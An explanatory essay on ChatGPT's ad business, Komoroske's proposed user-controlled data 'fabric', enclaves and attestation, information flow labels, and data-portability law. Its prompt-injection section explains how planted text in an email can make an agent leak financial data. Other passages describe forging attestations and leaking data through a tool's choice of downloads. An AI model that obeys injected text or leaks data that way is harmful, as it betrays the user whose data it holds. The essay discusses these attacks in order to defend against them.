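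OpenAI justified ads as a way to pay for wide access. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay." Komoroske had pointed to the same problem in *Bits and Bobs 10/20/25* (2025), after learning that only 5% of ChatGPT users paid. He concluded that OpenAI needed more engagement, or, less politely, "addiction."

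Well before OpenAI sold ads, Thompson argued on Stratechery that it needed an advertising model to beat Google as an aggregator. Ads would pay for more people to use ChatGPT more often, and OpenAI would learn more about each of them from how they responded to the ads, which would improve the answers and make ChatGPT harder to displace. Komoroske fears much the same mechanism, but he and Thompson disagree about whether users gain from it. Thompson's side has a point, since a ban on ads would leave many people with a worse assistant or none.

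The test began on 9 February. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Users can stop OpenAI from using their past chats and memory to choose ads, and those on the free tier can refuse ads altogether in exchange for fewer daily messages. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

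The second stage of Komoroske's prediction had partly come true within eight months of the essay, since stored context was helping to select sponsored content. But OpenAI labeled that content and let users opt out, so this was not the *subtle* steering he had predicted. Komoroske allows that a company could do ads in an assistant well, though he calls it "a tightrope walk across an alligator pit in a hurricane" and doubts that OpenAI has the culture or incentives for it.

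Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day the ad test began, after two years working on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policies, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, also published as DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig does not consider ads immoral and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worried that later ones would not, because the new business would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda.

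Hitzig points to Facebook as a precedent. It promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually abandoned both under pressure from advertising. She also cites reports that OpenAI already optimizes for daily active users, which is close to the engagement target it says it doesn't have. She would accept ads if a board had binding power over how the company uses conversations. She also suggests charging business customers extra to pay for free access, or having a cooperative control users' data on their behalf.

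OpenAI has since expanded its ad business quickly, announcing ads in 31 European countries in August and running them in 89 countries by October. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion on 31 August, which is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. Meta earned almost $50 for each of its daily users in 2024, so OpenAI has a strong reason to make its ads more effective.

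Some of its new tools are meant to do that. By August, advertisers could have the system aim for purchases or sign-ups instead of views and clicks. They could also use "custom audiences", which in online advertising are usually lists of people a business already knows. OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting in February, and it will have to restrict these audiences to keep that promise.

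OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. A user who clicks an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser. This is closer to Komoroske's persuasive friend than a labeled box is, although the user chooses to start the conversation. The agent should also know only what the user tells it, because the February rules give advertisers no access to chats or memories.

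There is little evidence yet that ads in an assistant work better than ads in a search engine. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through its usual paid search ads, but this is one advertiser, chosen for a company announcement. The saving may instead reflect low ad prices, as The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* suggests.

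None of this shows that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. A separate system chooses the ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to look for possible ads. A language model then interprets the chat and nominates candidates. The system also holds auctions for the placements, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Information passes from the conversation to the ads, and a failure in the ad system does not delay the answer.

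This design makes a particular ad less likely to change a particular answer. It would not stop OpenAI from training the model to recommend shopping more often, or to favor kinds of products that attract advertisers. Outside researchers could look for this by asking ChatGPT the same product questions every week and checking whether it recommends a brand more often after the brand starts to advertise. They would need to compare the brand with similar ones that don't advertise, since OpenAI also changes its models for other reasons.

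## What does Komoroske propose instead, and could it work?

OpenAI's limits on advertising hold only as long as OpenAI keeps to them. Komoroske wants a system whose operator could not read or sell a person's context even if it changed its mind. The proposal has four parts:

- Models stay separate from context. Users keep their context in a store of their own and can switch models without losing any of it.
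- Users pay for the computing they use. Komoroske told Every that a computer you don't pay for works for somebody else. Payment alone isn't enough, he added, because ChatGPT sells subscriptions and still tries to make itself hard to leave.
- Only the user's keys unlock the data, even when it sits on a company's servers.
- Rules travel with the data. A photo might carry a rule that software may analyze it but not transmit it, and every app would have to obey.

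Komoroske calls such a system a "fabric". He sees it as a complement to ChatGPT and thinks OpenAI's models would make a good engine for it because developers can use them without stored memory.

He also has a commercial interest in the idea. Common Tools, where he is chief executive, is building a fabric of this kind and would gain if people came to distrust assistants that hold their context. The company is a public benefit corporation, according to Every, so its charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit.

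### Export and local software

Someone who exports two years of chats to a smaller assistant has to trust two companies with them. Komoroske's point about all-or-nothing trust also applies to the second company, since it can do what it likes with the file. Export helps people leave an assistant, but it doesn't let them safely try an unfamiliar tool on their data.

Keeping all data on one's own devices removes the company. Komoroske likes the ideals of this "local-first" movement but told Every that it makes consumer products hard to build. If a phone and a laptop each hold a copy of the data, software has to reconcile the changes without knowing when the two will next connect. A switched-off laptop also can't respond to a request from the phone. He therefore wants a server that is always on but whose owner can't see inside it.

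### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Cloud company staff with enough access can normally inspect what a customer's program is doing. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running the program in encrypted memory. *HasTEE+* (Sarkar and Russo, 2024) describes the protected area, or *enclave*, as a unit that special hardware isolates from the rest of a shared machine.

Users also need to know which program is running in there. Remote attestation tells them:

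1. Developers publish the source code of the *runtime*, the program that will run people's tools and enforce the rules on their data.
2. Anyone can compute the runtime's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
3. When the server starts, its hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the two hashes. If they match, it can send the keys to the data.

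Few people would ever look at a hash, but many experts could check the same server, and one of them would probably notice if it ran altered code.

In the Every essay, Komoroske calls attestation "mathematical proof" of what software is running, but it doesn't show whether that software is any good. Gollamudi, Arden and Chong (2019), in *Information Flow Control for Distributed Trusted Execution Environments*, point out that protected hardware does not make the code inside it trustworthy. A server could run exactly the published program and still leak everyone's email because of a bug in it.

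### Contextual flow control

Komoroske calls the rules "contextual flow control", which combines two older ideas. One is *contextual integrity*, from Helen Nissenbaum, a professor at Cornell Tech, which holds that information should flow as people would expect from the setting in which they shared it. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Komoroske told Every that he once asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and the answer included the starting salary at his company. He had discussed signing bonuses with it six months earlier. He compares this to a therapist turning up at the office.

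*Information flow control* is about 50 years old. It attaches labels to data and follows them through a program, so if a program adds a secret number to a public one, the sum is labeled secret too. Bits and Bobs' *New laws of physics for software* (2024) compares the method to type checking, in which a compiler rejects code that tries to, say, multiply a name by a date. A tool that would break a privacy rule would fail the check, and a language model could keep rewriting it until it passed.

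Suppose a stranger has written a tool that plans trips:

1. The fabric brings in the user's email and calendar and labels both to say that tools may read them but not send them out.
2. The tool finds a flight confirmation in the email and two free evenings in the calendar.
3. It drafts an itinerary, which inherits the labels of both sources.
4. It shows the itinerary to the user, which the labels allow.
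5. A hidden line of code tries to send the itinerary to the tool's author. The runtime checks the labels and refuses.

The tool can still download a general list of museums, because that request contains nothing private. Looking up hotel prices is harder, because the travel dates come from the calendar. That would need another rule allowing the tool to send only those dates to a particular booking site.

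Komoroske says this breaks the iron triangle, because a stranger's code gets both sensitive data and network access. But the tool can use the network only for data it has not derived from the email or calendar. This is less than he claims, but it would still allow tools that browsers and phones rule out today.

Researchers have built parts of such a system. *User-Controlled Privacy* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2024) describes a way to enforce rules that users define, even against malicious developers. The contextual part is less advanced. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (Tschantz and Nissenbaum, 2023) reports progress on enforcing norms that restrict information flows, but says that researchers still need to understand how contexts form and what determines their purposes. For example, software can keep a user's calendar from leaving the system much more easily than it can determine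 whether the user's sister, who is also a colleague, should see Thursday's appointment.

### Ways around the protection

Komoroske told Every that even a Google engineer with physical access to the machine could not look inside. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail that undermines this claim. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and used the encrypted traffic to recover secret keys. These included the keys that sign attestations, which are statements about what code a server is running. An operator with such a key could run altered code and forge an attestation that it was unaltered. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop this kind of physical tampering.

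Nobody can carry out the attack over the internet, so the hardware still protects against most hackers and nosy employees. But Komoroske wants protection from the company that runs the servers, and a company that owns its data center can open the machines. Users would still have to trust somebody, though probably much less than they trust an assistant company today.

Data can also leave through the model. If the trip planner asks a commercial model to read the email, the text normally goes to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the user must trust that company's promise not to keep it. After reports that OpenAI was scanning conversations and referring some to the police, Komoroske wrote that one could argue the provider shouldn't have the queries at all. An open model could run inside protected hardware too, but users would then give up any better closed model.

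A tool can also leak data indirectly. The trip planner could download a picture of a cat if the user is away next week and a picture of a dog if not. Neither request contains anything from the calendar, yet the tool's author learns whether the user will be away. Sarkar and Russo note that the usual programming tools for enclaves do not track such leaks. A stricter runtime could track them by labeling the tool's decisions as well as its data, but a tool that had read the calendar might then be unable to download anything.

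This is a general problem with labels. In *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26* (2026), Komoroske imagines "viral" policies, under which combined data takes on the strictest rule that applies to any part of it, and calls the most restricted data "cursed". Language models make the problem worse. In an ordinary program, software can trace which inputs affected a result, but a model's answer may depend on any word in its prompt, so the safe assumption is that the answer carries every label in the prompt. If the prompt for planning a trip includes someone's medical notes, the itinerary becomes as restricted as the notes.

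The fabric could show the model less at a time, or make exceptions. Someone has to write the exceptions, and Komoroske doesn't think users should, because a mistake could be catastrophic. He expects people's preferences to overlap a lot once the rules are specific enough. Most people would then keep the defaults, and whoever wrote them would have some of the power Apple has over its App Store.

### Prompt injection and OpenClaw

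In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system treats that text as an instruction. Komoroske thinks agents cannot safely reach a mass market until someone finds a structural solution to it. He compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can block those commands because they follow a strict grammar. Ordinary language doesn't, so a model has no reliable way to tell information from instructions. If an agent can both read and send email, one spam message asking for financial data could be enough to leak the data.

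In September 2025 Komoroske argued that smarter models would bring smaller and smaller gains because attackers adapt. He cited Anthropic's new browser agent, against which about 11% of test attacks had succeeded. Two months later Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against a newer model on a different test. Models have therefore improved faster than he implied, but a 1% success rate is still very useful to an attacker who can send a million emails.

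Contextual flow control would help most against data theft. If spam tricked the trip planner's model, the runtime would still block the outgoing message. It would help less against sabotage, such as a fake hotel in the itinerary. Labels can also record how far to trust data, so that nothing based on a stranger's email could trigger a purchase. But real invitations and booking confirmations often come from strangers, and the user would have to approve each of those by hand.

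In January 2026 many people began using OpenClaw without waiting for a solution. This open-source agent, first known as Clawdbot and then as Moltbot, runs on the user's own computer and can connect to almost any file or account. Komoroske called it the most interesting thing in AI since ChatGPT, and also "catastrophically insecure". He wrote that no company would have dared to build it, but people wanted it so badly that they were "chewing through the wires". He found it funny that some people ran it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and then gave it all their sensitive data anyway.

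OpenClaw is good evidence that people want software that works across all their data, but much weaker evidence that they want Komoroske's version. OpenClaw's users already had their own context on their own hardware, without enclaves or labels. If models keep getting better at resisting prompt injection, many people may settle for that setup.

### The Resonant Computing Manifesto

Komoroske and 13 others set out the values behind the proposal in a short document. He circulated it as *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* on 22 October 2025, and the group launched it at a WIRED event on 5 December (Willison, 2025). The drafters include Willison, Geoffrey Litt and Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, so several of the people cited in support of Komoroske's argument are also his collaborators.

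The manifesto calls for software that is private, dedicated to its user's interests, plural (no single entity controls it), adaptable to individual needs, and prosocial (it helps people connect and cooperate). The October draft said users must keep "full control" of their data and context. The launch version calls people the "primary stewards" of their context and acknowledges that data often involves others. The later wording is more realistic, since an email belongs in some sense to both its sender and its recipient.

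Early signatories included the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the writer Eric Ries. The manifesto's newsletter, Resonant Computing, later announced that the investor Esther Dyson and the video maker Hank Green had also signed, and that a first gathering would take place in New York in March 2026.

*On the resonant computing manifesto* (2025) complains that the manifesto lacks soul. *The “Resonant Computing Manifesto” is not very good* (2025) goes through it line by line, asking what "context" means and how controlling it gives anyone power. Komoroske's essays answer that question better than the manifesto does. The critique also argues that software built on a language model cannot work exclusively for its user, because the model's makers choose the training data and the safeguards, and that the cost of training conflicts with the principle of plurality. Komoroske's remedy mostly doesn't address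 this problem. A user who owns all their context still gets answers from a model that someone else trained, and the training may influence them more than the context does, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest.

Masnick wrote on Techdirt that the most common response was to ask how anyone would build such software. For anything involving social identity, he recommends the AT Protocol, which underlies Bluesky, a social network whose board he sits on. Each user has a personal repository that many apps can read and write to, and the user can move it to another host without losing followers. More than 40 million people have accounts, which shows that apps can work without owning their users' data. But the data is open to everyone by default. That suits public posts but would be disastrous for private chats with an assistant.

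### Would people use it?

Common Tools' public work is for programmers. skills.sh's *ct*, a listing for the company's command-line tool, showed 47 installs in May 2026. In July, Vibe Index's *commontoolsinc/labs* listed 13 add-ons in the company's code repository, for tasks such as reviewing code and building web components. These tools are far from a product that could test what ordinary people would do.

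Shipper doubted that users care about this kind of protection. He pointed out that cryptocurrency's early supporters wanted to do without middlemen, but people then flocked to Coinbase, which is one. Komoroske replied that a product for people who care about the principle ends up like Mastodon, a social network he considers pure but finicky. He would rather follow Bluesky, which people can use without knowing how it works. If they get suspicious, they can ask a more technical friend, who has read something by someone who checked the code. He expects the first users to be tinkerers who come for new features.

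Bluesky is a mixed precedent, because most of its users keep their accounts on servers that Bluesky runs. It is also free, whereas Komoroske wants users to pay, and few ChatGPT users do. Komoroske answers that people already spend much more on coding agents than on chatbots. They do so because the agents get work done, so a fabric would probably have to be sold on its usefulness, with privacy as a bonus.

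### AOL, Yahoo and the next aggregator

Komoroske told Every that ChatGPT is "kind of the AOL of this era". AOL brought much of America online through its own chat rooms and services, and its customers then discovered the open web, which outgrew AOL. He hopes people will likewise first use language models through ChatGPT and then move to an open system. Asked why AOL died, he said he didn't remember exactly, and admitted the comparison might be wishful.

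AOL mainly sold dial-up connections, and it lost customers when cable and telephone companies offered faster ones. The open web contributed to AOL's decline, but so did other large companies. AOL also had far less information about its customers than ChatGPT has about its users. And the web already existed when people began to leave AOL, while Komoroske says "the web of AI" has yet to appear.

In February 2026 Komoroske also compared the current stage of AI to the time when Yahoo was the biggest thing and Google did not exist. The comparison offers little reassurance, since Google replaced Yahoo and became Thompson's main example of an aggregator.

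A successful fabric could go the same way. According to the February notes, people would first use it to connect their existing services, then leave more and more data in it, and each new user would attract collaborators and software. Toolmakers would have to go where the users were, so the fabric would fit Thompson's definition of an aggregator better than a plain chatbot does. Komoroske hopes for an "open aggregator", with the benefits of a crowd and no central control. Open-source code and user-held keys would help, because customers could move to another host. But Android is open source too, and most phone makers outside China still depend on Google's app store. Common Tools would also make most of the investment at the start. Komoroske himself writes that a company in that position can capture an open ecosystem, and that several powerful investors are safer than one.

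### What the law could add

Shipper asked Komoroske which single law he would pass as dictator for a day, and Komoroske couldn't name one. He worries about the indirect effects of regulation and prefers to look for technical changes that make a system develop differently. On Techdirt, Masnick tells developers to stop waiting for regulators.

Europe's experience partly supports them. The digital rights group EFF argues that people have a right to export their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but few places to use that right, because of limits on what they can export and lax enforcement. *Interoperability and the DMA in Action* (2024), a report on developers' experience with the EU's newer rules for the largest platforms, cites a finding that exported Facebook data was largely useless for building a competitor, partly because it left out interactions with other people.

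Chat histories should be more useful than that, because an assistant can serve one person well without knowing their friends. But the GDPR's portability right covers data that people provide, and European regulators' guidance excludes the conclusions a company draws from it. Those conclusions make up much of an assistant's memory.

The Data Transfer Initiative's *The complex problem space of data portability* (2023) distinguishes portability from interoperability, which lets people on different services communicate. Interoperability would greatly help someone whose friends are all on Facebook, but it would do less for someone leaving ChatGPT. A law requiring the access to stored memories that Moure and colleagues propose would help that person more.

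Komoroske's fabric would need something similar. He says people could leave their data in existing services while the fabric reads it and writes the results back. This works only if those services cooperate, and Salesforce's treatment of Glean suggests that some won't. A law can require a company to share data, which better encryption can't do. Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust for Data Portability Within the DMA Framework* expects demand to drive portability eventually but accepts that regulation can get it started.

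However, the rules may not be compatible. DTI's *Our regular regulatory roundup* (2026) compares the separate efforts of the EU, Britain, Japan and others to jigsaw pieces cut by different people. Google can afford to comply with several incompatible sets of rules, but a startup trying to connect all of a person's data might have to pick one country.
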